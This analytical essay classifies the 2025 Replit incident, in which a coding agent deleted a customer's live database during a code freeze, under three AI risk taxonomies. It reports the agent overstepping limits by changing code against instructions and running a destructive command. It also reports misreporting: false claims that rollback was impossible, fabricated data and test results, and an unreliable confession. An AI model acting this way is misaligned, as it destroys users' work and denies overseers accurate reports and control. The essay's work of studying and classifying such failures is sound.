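# Classifying the 2025 Replit database deletion under three AI risk taxonomies

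## The deletion, the three schemes and what classifying an incident involves

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a customer's live database during a ban on all changes, then gave him false information about whether he could recover it. The customer got his data back, and Replit changed its product. It is less clear what kind of failure this was. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may have acted against an instruction it had in some sense understood, and an engineer would respond differently in each case.

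Google DeepMind, an international panel of scientists and a research group at MIT have each published a scheme for classifying AI risks. The schemes use different criteria, so the same deletion can belong to a different category in each. Some of the classifications depend on unpublished facts about the agent.

### The event and the words for it

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was "vibe coding", which means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving most of the programming to an AI. After nine days, by SaaStr's account, Replit's agent deleted a database of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The business magazine Fortune reported that the agent did this during a declared freeze and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not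 work, but this was wrong, and he recovered the data manually. The agent had also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to *Incident 1152*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also runs commands itself. A simpler assistant might suggest a command that deletes a database, but a person would have to run it. An agent can run the command itself and delete the data. The agent in this case was a Replit product built on language models, which the technology site The Stack reported were a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. "The AI" in a sentence about the deletion may therefore mean the models or the whole product, including its tools and permissions.

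A production database is the live database that a running application and its users depend on. Developers normally try out changes on a separate test copy, where an error does little harm. The Stack questioned the word "production" in this case because the application looked like a quickly built pet project. A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software or its data. It may be enforced by a technical lock, or it may be only an instruction, which works as long as everyone obeys it. A rollback restores an application or database to an earlier saved state.

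The coverage also used less technical language, with headlines describing the agent as "going rogue" and lying to cover its tracks. The agent's own output included the explanation that it had panicked. These words assume a conclusion about what happened inside the system. Fortune's report was more careful about the rollback claim, leaving open whether the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. "Misreporting" is a more neutral term for the agent's false statements and fabricated material, whatever their cause.

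### Risks and incidents

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of things that could happen. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the MIT scheme, defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. An entry does not need a date or a victim, so "AI systems that fail under unusual conditions" is a valid entry even if no system has yet failed that way.

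*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AI Incident Database counts a risk as an incident only once it has caused harm or nearly caused it. The paper gives the example of image-recognition software that can be fooled by slight changes to a street sign. Until somebody exploits that weakness, the database files it as an "issue" rather than an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as requiring actual harm.

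*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. The Replit case meets these criteria fairly easily. It has a date, a named product, a destructive command that the agent itself ran, an affected business and several published accounts. It qualifies even though Lemkin recovered his data, because the guide does not require the harm to be severe or lasting.

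An event can pass the test without the allegations being confirmed, because the database records public allegations without establishing whether each is true. Incident 1152 therefore uses the word "reportedly" throughout. The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has a machine-written explanation that justifies its inclusion partly by "permanent data loss", although Fortune had reported that Lemkin got the data back. Anyone who classified the event from the OECD entry alone would start with a wrong fact about the harm.

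### Three schemes built for other purposes

Each of the three schemes has a different purpose, which explains a good deal about where the boundaries between its categories fall. None was written mainly to classify single past events.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its scheme in April 2025, three months before the deletion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They aim to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. They sort risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), grouping together those that similar countermeasures can address. Misuse and misalignment, for instance, are separate because defending against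 a hostile person takes different measures from defending against a hostile AI. Where there is no adversary, as with mistakes, they expect ordinary safety engineering such as testing to provide most of the protection.

The deletion of a database of executives and companies falls far below that bar for severity. Shah and colleagues also warn that their four areas are not a categorisation, since they overlap and do not cover everything. Applying the areas to the Replit deletion is still reasonable, because Shah and colleagues define them by abstract features, such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, and state that they therefore apply to harms from AI in general.

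The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments backed the idea of a shared scientific account of AI risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts. Both editions summarise evidence for policymakers but do not recommend particular policies.

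The second edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divides malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. The first edition also listed bias under malfunctions, but Bengio and colleagues dropped it when they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. The headings are primarily chapters of a literature review, and they come with descriptions and examples more than rules for borderline cases. But they do cover past events, and the documented failures listed under reliability include a legal brief that cited a non-existent precedent. The Replit deletion happened between the two editions, and the second draws on evidence published before December 2025.

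The MIT AI Risk Repository first appeared in 2024, and the journal *Patterns* published it in 2026. Slattery and colleagues wanted to build a common vocabulary because authors use the same words for different risks. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance. The team searched the literature, selected 74 documents that classify AI risks, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They then tried to fit these risks into an existing taxonomy, revising it repeatedly until the categories fit the risks.

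The AI Risk Repository classifies risks in two ways, because some authors sort risks by cause and others by result. Its Causal Taxonomy records who or what caused a risk, whether it was caused intentionally, and at what stage. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains of hazard and harm.

Slattery and colleagues sorted other people's descriptions of risks, and they tried to classify each one as its author had presented it. A past event has no single author, and witnesses, reporters and a company concerned for its reputation may present it differently. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not formally studied whether outsiders can use the categories consistently on new risks. A sister project, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes in *How is AI harming us?*, nevertheless applies them to past events. This project, the AI Incident Tracker, uses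 language models to classify 1,600 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database under the MIT taxonomies, among others.

### From facts to labels

Researchers often call assigning categories "coding". Slattery and colleagues, for example, write that they coded 1,480 of their 1,725 risks against the Causal Taxonomy. That usage could be confusing here because the incident involves a coding agent and a code freeze. From here on, *code* means only software, and a *label* is the category that a scheme assigns to an event.

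Two competent people can read the same incident reports, apply the same criteria and still assign different labels. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the same ten incidents from the raw reports, using the same written criteria and no outside knowledge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act. They had to discuss their differences to reach a consensus. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and neither severity nor the AI Act tiers belong to the three schemes discussed here, but similar disagreements could arise with them.

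The best protection is to make each judgement separately and in the open, and for the Replit deletion that means five steps.

The first step is to establish the facts before consulting any scheme, and to note who vouches for each one. This matters more than usual here because so much of the public record comes from Lemkin's own posts. The Stack pointed out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot check a classification that depends on the wording of a prompt.

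The next step is to split the event into acts. "The Replit incident" covers at least a deletion, a breach of the freeze, a false statement about rollback and some invented data, and one label may not suit them all. The MIT pilot had a similar problem because it allowed only one category per taxonomy for each incident. The MIT team suggested that future work might score every category for relevance instead. Splitting the event before classifying it avoids part of the problem, since a single act is less likely than a whole episode to fit several categories.

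The next step is to compare each act with the scheme's definitions, including their footnotes, because words such as "knowingly" and "intentional" can have a technical sense that differs from the everyday one. The rules for cases that fit more than one category also matter. For DeepMind's scheme, Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to be mixtures and advise drawing countermeasures from every area involved. When a risk spans several MIT domains, Slattery and colleagues pick the most relevant one. The same ambiguous act could therefore get two labels under DeepMind's scheme and one under MIT's, even when there is no disagreement about what happened.

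The fourth step, comparing the results, therefore includes finding the source of each difference. Some differences arise only because one scheme sorts by remedy and another by cause or harm. Others arise because a fact is missing, such as what information the agent had when it ran the destructive command. Differences of the second kind are worth identifying because Replit's logs might resolve them.

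The last step is to work out what would follow if each label were correct. Under DeepMind's scheme, "mistake" points towards better testing and automatic checks on an agent's actions before they take effect, while "misalignment" points towards changes in training and treating the agent as an insider whom nobody should fully trust. If both labels led to the same repair, an engineer would not need to choose between them. Someone counting cases of misaligned AI behaviour in 2025 would still have to decide whether to include the Replit deletion.

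## What happened, act by act, and how good the evidence is

Almost everything the public knows about the deletion comes from Jason Lemkin and Amjad Masad. Lemkin posted on X while he worked, with screenshots of the agent's messages, and Masad responded there on 20 July 2025. Most news reports quote the same few posts, so a claim that appears in ten articles may still come from one person. Some of the most repeated details, including the number of deleted records, come from the agent's messages, which were wrong on at least one important point.

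### The timeline

Lemkin first wrote about Replit on 12 July. He had built a prototype in a few hours and was delighted with it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which follows his posts day by day. By Day 7 he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and had called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

The next day his mood changed, and he complained that the agent had been deceptive all day, had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about a unit test (an automatic check that one small part of a program works). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) also dates his complaints about invented data to Day 8 and his discovery of the deletion to Day 9.

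LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces several of the posts with their dates. In the Day 9 post, dated 18 July, Lemkin wrote that "yesterday" he and the agent had rewritten the application's core pages by the end of the day, "And then -- it deleted our production database." This suggests that the agent deleted the database late on 17 July. Lemkin seems to have noticed when he returned to the project. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes a message in which the agent reported that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty.

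Lemkin then questioned the agent. It agreed that it had deleted the database, named the command it had run, and listed the damage as 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. It also told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin reported in another post dated 18 July that the rollback had worked.

The Register dates that last post 19 July, and its other dates also seem to be a day late, which a difference in time zones would explain. Masad wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, which supports the earlier dates because 18 July was a Friday. The AI Incident Database also uses 18 July.

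Masad made a public statement on Sunday 20 July. He confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and announced changes to the product. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to find out what had gone wrong. Lemkin had meanwhile gone back to using Replit. He soon reported that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

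### The fact sheet

Replit had originally given each application a single database for both development and live data. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's blog, that sharing one database made changes simpler but created risks when an application went live. Lemkin did not know about this setup. His company, SaaStr, concedes in its account of the incident, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, that nobody there had imagined that the preview and live versions would share one database.

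The table below lists each act separately and rates the evidence for it. "Documented" means both sides confirm the point, or the party with access to the records admits it. "One party" means only Lemkin or only the agent's output supports it. "Inferred" means someone concluded it from other facts.

| Act | What the sources support | Main sources | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | The agent kept changing code after Lemkin told it to stop | Lemkin's posts in LatestLY and The Register; SaaStr | One party. Masad acknowledged the complaint without confirming particular breaches |
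| Destructive command on live data | The agent deleted data from the production database | Masad's post in LatestLY; screenshots transcribed by 80 Level | Deletion documented. The exact command comes only from the agent |
| Claim that rollback was impossible | The agent made the claim, and it was false | Lemkin's post in LatestLY; Replit's user guide, quoted by The Stack | Wording from one party. Existence of a working rollback documented |
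| Fabricated data and test results | The agent invented data and gave false test results | Lemkin, in The Register and Tom's Hardware | One party. A link to the deletion is inferred |
| Explanation that it "panicked" | The agent produced this explanation when Lemkin questioned it | Screenshots transcribed by 80 Level | One party, through screenshots. Its truth as an explanation is unsupported |
| Platform's choice to allow access | An agent doing development work could reach live data | Masad's post in LatestLY; SaaStr; Thom | Documented |

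The evidence is strongest for the deletion and the platform's choice. Masad had access to Replit's records and a commercial reason to dispute Lemkin's story if he could, but he wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database", which concedes both points.

### The freeze and the eleven warnings

Lemkin's application contained a file, `replit.md`, with standing instructions for the agent. According to the agent, it included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." Lemkin also gave instructions in the conversation. No technical control enforced any of these instructions, and SaaStr concluded that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

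It is unclear when the freeze began. Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten core pages earlier on the day of the deletion, so a ban on all changes cannot have covered the whole day. He also described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes", which suggests there had been several. A timestamped copy of the conversation would show which instruction was in force when the data was deleted.

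The sources also differ on the meaning of Lemkin's well-known remark that he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something. In SaaStr's account, the warnings were about changes during the freeze. The Register took the remark from a video in which Lemkin described several errors, and quotes it immediately after mentioning a database of fictional people, so "not to do this" could equally refer to inventing data. The deletion clearly went against Lemkin's instructions on either reading, but the remark is weak evidence of how often he had prohibited changes to the database.

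### Which command deleted the data

The command the agent named was `npm run db:push`. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a blog post by the database-tool maker Prisma, explains that "push" commands like this one update a database to match the schema in the program's code. A schema describes a database's tables and columns. Developers use these commands to change a test database quickly. On a live database, the same command can remove a table that the code no longer mentions, and all its data.

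The agent gave an odd explanation for running the command. It said it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty, and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, the tool that compares the code with the database, had reported "No changes detected". But if the database was already empty, something else had emptied it, and if Drizzle had found nothing to change, a push should not have deleted anything.

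Several explanations are possible. The data may have been intact while the agent's queries failed for an unrelated reason. The script may have done more than its name suggests, since `npm run` runs whatever commands a project has stored under that name. Or an earlier action may have destroyed the data, and the agent later named the wrong one. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not that it used this command or that it had already seen an empty database.

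### Whether the loss was permanent

Lemkin reported on 18 July that the rollback of the deleted database had worked, and SaaStr later described the recovery as successful. The OECD monitor's reference to "permanent data loss" is therefore an error.

At first, the only information available was the agent's claim that the operation could not be reversed, and some early coverage, including Analytics India Magazine's, repeated it as fact. The OECD monitor's machine-written text may have picked up the claim from a similar report. But the monitor's record is dated 19 July, and Lemkin had posted the correction by then.

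Accounts also differ over who recovered the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says Lemkin recovered it "manually". Fast Company, which interviewed Masad, wrote that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data", as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. These accounts are probably compatible, since Lemkin's own post credits the rollback feature. He seems to have started a recovery that Replit's software carried out. No source describes Replit's staff restoring the database for him.

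A Replit rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, according to the user guide that The Stack quotes, so Lemkin could have recovered all his records and still lost some recent work. None of the accounts mentions missing records, but none describes a systematic check either.

### Whether the fake data was a cover-up

According to many reports, the agent deleted the real records and then invented false ones to hide the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) places the invented reports and user data after the deletion and describes them as an attempt to conceal it. The OECD entry also describes the fabricated data as a way to "cover up the error".

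The chronology doesn't fit well with the claim that Replit's agent faked data to hide the deletion. Lemkin was already complaining about fake data, fake reports and false test results on Day 8, before he knew of any deletion. He did describe a cover-up, but of "bugs and issues" in the program. Reporters appear to have applied that accusation to the deletion that followed.

It is harder to tell when the records of roughly 4,000 fictional people were created. The Register's report lists them, without a date, among the "other errors" that Lemkin described in his video. He said in the video that he had spent "a weekend of vibe hacking". The fictional records probably came before the deletion if he meant 12 and 13 July, but they may have come after it if he meant 19 and 20 July.

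Even if the agent created the invented records later, that would not make them a cover-up. When Lemkin returned, the agent told him that the database appeared empty, but it would have looked full if the agent had replaced the missing data with 4,000 invented people. The records could also have had an ordinary purpose, because developers routinely fill unfinished applications with sample data. This would not excuse the agent if Lemkin had prohibited it or if the agent had presented the records as real.

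SaaStr's account states that the agent "attempted to conceal the action" but doesn't explain how. The best candidate for concealment is probably the agent's message about the empty database, which suggested that "something happened" to clear the data without mentioning any command by the agent. A person who wrote this after deleting the data would be evading responsibility. The agent may have been doing something similar, or the text it was working from may no longer have included a record of the earlier command. The published screenshots are consistent with both explanations.

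### Whether the agent lied about rollback

The agent falsely claimed that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. It also falsely claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

The agent seems to have made its claim about the rollback feature out of ignorance, though it stated the claim confidently. Masad wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr gives the same explanation. Replit's public user guide did state that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out when it mocked Lemkin for not having read it. But the guide would have been little help if the agent did not look it up.

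Missing documentation is a poorer explanation for the agent's claim that all versions were gone. The claim concerned the agent's own actions and their results, and the agent could have checked it by looking for saved checkpoints, if it had a tool for doing so. It may have inferred the claim from its mistaken belief about rollback, in which case it presented a guess as an observation.

Either statement would be a lie in the ordinary sense only if the agent had information that a rollback would work and denied it in order to mislead. No published evidence shows this. Lemkin put "lie" in quotation marks when he asked why it had happened, and he later told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The evidence suggests that the agent made an unsupported guess. However, Masad is the only source with inside knowledge of what documentation the agent had, and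 a missing document is less embarrassing for his company than a deceptive product.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

The agent's apparent confession is some of the weakest evidence about why the deletion happened, though many reports treated it as the most revealing part of the story. The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", admitted to violating explicit instructions and, when Lemkin asked, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

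When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates an answer from the text in its context, not from a stored record of its motives. That text may include earlier commands, error messages and the user's accusations. The answer can be correct, particularly when the text includes a record of what happened, but the model can produce an equally fluent explanation without one. A person might write "I panicked" after a disaster at work, so a model trained on human writing could produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic had affected its behaviour.

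Lemkin's questions were also leading. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and repeated most of his wording. An investigator would avoid asking a human witness a question like that, because agreement is weak evidence. The problem is worse with language models, which have a well-known tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe.

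People give weight to human confessions partly because a worker who admits to destroying a database may lose their job, and so has a reason not to admit it falsely. The agent faced no comparable risk. Its apologies were already unreliable before the deletion. On Day 8, Lemkin had it write an apology email that he said contained lies or half-truths.

Parts of the confession look wrong. The agent claimed to have destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been using it for about nine days. It also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but he restored it the same day. If these statements are rejected, there is little reason to accept "I panicked", which comes from the same messages and is harder to check.

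The messages still have some value as evidence because they include the names of a command and a file, which Lemkin or Replit could check against their records. They also show that the agent had access to the text of the freeze instruction when it wrote the reply, but not that it had access when it ran the command. This gap matters a good deal for any classification that depends on what information an AI system had when it acted.

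*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured how often agents misreport damage to a database. Six small open-weight models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. Some tasks contained hazards such as a code freeze, and software compared the resulting database with the agent's own report. After damaging a database, agents failed to give a usable account of it at least a fifth of the time, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change. These models were much smaller than those reportedly behind Replit's agent, so the percentages do not transfer to Lemkin's case. But the experiment shows that agents can give false accounts of database damage without anyone pressing them for a confession.

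### What nobody has published

Four missing pieces would settle most of the open points.

The most useful evidence would be the full command log, with times and outputs. It would show whether `db:push` deleted the data, whether anything had emptied the database earlier, and when the agent created the fictional records.

Lemkin's screenshots show selected messages, mostly from after the deletion, rather than the agent's full context, meaning all the text the model received at each step. SaaStr reports more than 100 hours of work on the project. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent may work from a shortened version of the earlier conversation. A warning that Lemkin typed in the morning may not have reached the model in the evening. The instruction in `replit.md` might have reached it more reliably, if Replit's software supplied that file at every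 step.

The model's identity is also uncertain. The Stack named two Claude models but did not explain how it knew or which one issued the command. Masad's statement refers only to the "Replit agent". Without the model's name and version, and the instructions Replit added, outsiders cannot rerun the situation to see how often the system makes the same choice.

The last is the postmortem, which Masad promised would "determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published it. The closest substitute is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a blog post of about 600 words that mainly announces new product features, including separate databases for development and live use. Replit may have completed an internal investigation and shared the results with Lemkin, but that would not help anyone else classify the event.

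### Two attempts to reconstruct the case

Two papers from 2026 assess how much of the incident an investigator could reconstruct. They reach rather different conclusions, largely because they assume access to different evidence.

Solozobov's *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) breaks an agent's decision into seven parts and checks whether the available record provides each one. For the Replit case, he finds full evidence of the action and of who was operating the system, and partial evidence of the inputs and of the state of the database afterwards. He finds no evidence of the policy behind the decision or of the limits of the agent's authority. He classes the model's reasoning as "opaque", meaning it took place but outsiders cannot inspect it. With one point for full evidence and half a point for partial evidence, the case scores three out of seven, or 42.9%.

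The general pattern is convincing, since outsiders know much more about what the agent did than about why, and Solozobov also found the reasoning opaque in sample records from all six commercial systems he examined. The precise score is less reliable because he alone classified the evidence and he took his facts from the OECD entry, which omits a good deal. For example, it omits the rule from `replit.md` quoted in Lemkin's screenshots, which is at least partial evidence of the policy that should have applied.

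The OECD entry also does not name a command. Solozobov supplied `DROP DATABASE`, a standard instruction for deleting an entire database, and calls the case the "Replit DROP DATABASE incident". He says that he reconstructed this from public reports and did not have a log. A reader who missed that caveat could easily conclude that the agent ran `DROP DATABASE`, but the only command in the agent's published messages is `npm run db:push`. "Full evidence" of the action therefore means that his reconstructed record contains an action, which may not be the one the agent took.

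Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, treat the case as an insurance problem. On scales from 0 to 3, they give it 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for the prospect of an insurance payment. The control score is 0 because only instructions stood between the agent and the live data, and they do not count an instruction as a boundary if the system can still carry out the prohibited action. Their overall verdict is "unbounded", as it is for any case that scores 0 for control.

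The score for control is well founded because Masad's statement directly supports it. When an agent has fabricated data or misstated the recovery options, Leung and colleagues advise investigators to rely on logs, the state of the database and backup records rather than the agent's narrative. They do not apply the same caution when they describe the creation of the 4,000 fictional users as apparently masking the deletion, an interpretation for which the timeline gives little support.

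Leung and colleagues give the evidence a score of 2, which looks generous. A 2 requires someone to have kept the relevant logs and matched them with one another, and their rules require the lower score when the evidence is insufficient. They reason that public accounts "suggest" such records were available. Replit probably had them, since Masad expected a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, but no outsider has been able to check whether the records were complete.

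## Classifying it under Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Two of Google DeepMind's four areas are easy to rule out for the Replit deletion. The other two, misalignment and mistakes, are much harder to tell apart, because both cover harm that an AI system causes and its developer did not want. They differ in whether the system "knew" what it was doing, and Shah and colleagues use that word broadly enough to include knowledge the system cannot put into words.

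### The four definitions

Shah and colleagues define the areas roughly as follows:

- Misuse: the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. An example is a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that human overseers accept after checking, although it knows they are wrong.
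- Mistakes: the AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. An agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

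The paper is about "severe harm", but its four risk areas also apply to smaller incidents. Shah and colleagues set a high threshold for severe harm and would not count even a self-driving car crash, because human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly. The areas overlap and leave gaps, so one act can have two labels or none.

### Ruling out misuse and structural risk

Misuse requires a user who wants the harm. Lemkin had banned changes, and the lost data was his own. Letting an agent work for days on an application with live data was arguably careless, but carelessness is not misuse under this definition. None of the published accounts mentions an outside attacker.

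The case for structural risk is stronger. Several parties contributed to the outcome, including Replit, Lemkin and the company that made the model. Replit also had a commercial incentive to keep its product simple, and a single shared database was simpler. Shah and colleagues name incentives and culture as the main drivers of structural risk, so the incident might seem to fit.

However, the deletion fails the definition's counterfactual test, because a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Replit later introduced separate databases for development and live use, which would have kept the agent's command away from the live data. Structural harms also develop slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, whereas a database command takes seconds.

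### What it means for an AI system to know something

In a footnote to their short definition of misalignment, Shah and colleagues warn that they use a "very expansive notion" of knowledge and refer readers to a more precise definition later in the paper. Under that definition, an AI system's behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would disapprove of.

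A reason is intrinsic if the AI system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training, even if the system can't describe it. Researchers can sometimes train a probe, a small program that reads information from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If a probe could predict the reason from those numbers, the reason would count as intrinsic, and the system would have "known" about it in this technical sense.

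An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes a normally funny joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because the AI did not know the fact that made it harmful.

Intrinsic reasons come in two overlapping kinds: incorrect inputs to training, such as a reward for the wrong behaviour, and flawed cognition, which includes false beliefs and unwanted goals. Some of the examples are much milder than the word "misalignment" suggests, such as a loan system with a statistical bias against a minority group. Another is a stock-trading system whose training rewarded it for making money and penalised it only when it got caught insider trading. Shah and colleagues would call this system misaligned even if it came to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

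They also include systems that cause harm without trying to hide it, so knowing whether Replit's agent attempted a cover-up would not settle how to classify the deletion. Much of the news coverage focused on that question.

The short definition depends on whether the system knew about the harmful consequences, and the long one depends on whether the cause of the harm was inside the system. These are not quite equivalent, because a system can have a harmful habit but no information about the harm that will follow on a particular occasion.

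### The case for misalignment

The best argument for misalignment is that Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, whereas the AI in the funeral example lacks the one fact that would have stopped it. Lemkin had instructed the agent to make no changes without permission. Because that instruction applied to every change, the agent could obey it without knowing what the database contained, who was using it or whether anyone could restore it.

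The agent may also have broken a second rule. SFist describes screenshots in which it admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If that instruction existed, the agent should have stopped to ask even if it had concluded that the freeze was over. The admission comes from the same unreliable messages as the "panic" explanation, but Lemkin could check the instruction's wording against his own files, which he could not do with a motive.

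A plausible intrinsic reason would be a tendency to put finishing the task ahead of the user's restrictions. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass tests. If that training includes few situations where the model should stop and wait, the model may learn to fix any apparent fault at once. Shah and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, the reward encourages behaviour that the designers don't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is compatible with several goals and the model learns the wrong one. For example, the goals "get the application working" and "get the application working within the user's limits" produce the same behaviour until a user sets a limit.

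Nobody has published evidence that this happened in the training of the model behind Replit's agent, but the tendency is common enough in coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, DeepMind analyzed a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged problems came from overzealous agents rather than malicious intent. Excessive zeal is a trait of the model, so it would count as an intrinsic reason.

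Lemkin complained that the agent constantly ignored freezes, and he reported another breach after the deletion. An unusual circumstance in the agent's environment would be more likely to cause one failure than a series. But a fault in Replit's software that kept dropping his instructions before they reached the model would also cause a series, so the repetition is only modest evidence about the model.

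Replit's agent could still count as misaligned even though it doesn't look much like an adversary, which is how Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI in their overview of the four areas. It ran a routine command and then admitted it. They also include a biased loan system under misalignment, and that is not much of an adversary either. The description fits the cases that worry them most, such as deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that Replit's agent did this.

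### The case for a mistake

The agent said it ran the command because the database appeared empty and a tool had reported that there was nothing to change. If that is true, the agent had no reason to expect the command to destroy more than a thousand executive records. Its position would have been much like that of the power-grid agent, which lacks a fact about the physical state of a line. However, this argument relies on an explanation that the agent gave afterwards and that does not entirely make sense.

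The shared database provides a better argument because it does not depend on the agent's explanation. Running `npm run db:push` on a separate test copy would have done little damage, but Replit had connected development work to the live data. Like the joke at the funeral, the command would normally have been fine and was harmful because of its surroundings. Even the people at SaaStr did not know about the connection, and no published source shows whether the agent's instructions mentioned it.

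Replit's software may also have shortened the earlier conversation, so that the freeze instruction was no longer in the model's input when it deleted the database. For this classification, the model would then count as not having been told about the freeze, however many times Lemkin had typed his warning.

Shah and colleagues discuss similar situations under the risk area of mistakes. Doctors often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. A system that splits a large problem into nested subproblems may also work on one without knowing the goals and constraints of the whole.

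The strength of these arguments depends on which fact the agent was missing. If it had the freeze instruction and was wrong only about the database's contents, its error excuses little. The instruction ruled out changes whether or not the agent considered them safe, and an unexpectedly empty database during a freeze is a strong reason to stop and ask the user.

### Errors of judgement fit both areas

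Contrary to the assumption so far, the agent may have had all the information it needed and drawn the wrong conclusion, for instance by misreading a failed query as an empty database. In that case, the definitions support conflicting classifications.

Shah and colleagues write that mistakes happen "due to a lack of capabilities or information". Misreading a query is a lack of capability, which makes it a mistake. But they also list flawed beliefs inside the model among the intrinsic reasons behind misalignment. A false belief that the database is empty is one such belief, so the same error is also misalignment.

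Their own example of a present-day mistake has this problem. An AI system failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The system was not missing any information comparable to the fact that the user was at a funeral. It failed because the model itself could not tell a joke from serious advice. Applied strictly, the intrinsic test would classify the pizza advice as misalignment, yet Shah and colleagues call it a mistake. Under the strict test, only cases of missing information would count as mistakes, and it would be hard to see why they mention capabilities at all.

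The most sensible way to reconcile the two passages is to emphasise that the system must be able, in principle, to predict an intrinsic reason. A model with no internal sign that a post is a joke cannot predict that repeating it will cause harm, whereas a model that has such a sign and repeats the joke anyway could in principle have predicted it. The classification then depends on the information in the system, and not simply on whether the fault was in the model.

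Another passage supports this interpretation. Shah and colleagues count everything the system contains as knowledge, including built-in habits that resemble a person's unconscious biases, but they exclude side effects the system has no information about. If somebody asks an AI to design a new chemical compound and the compound has destructive properties the AI did not foresee, Shah and colleagues would generally treat the harm as a mistake.

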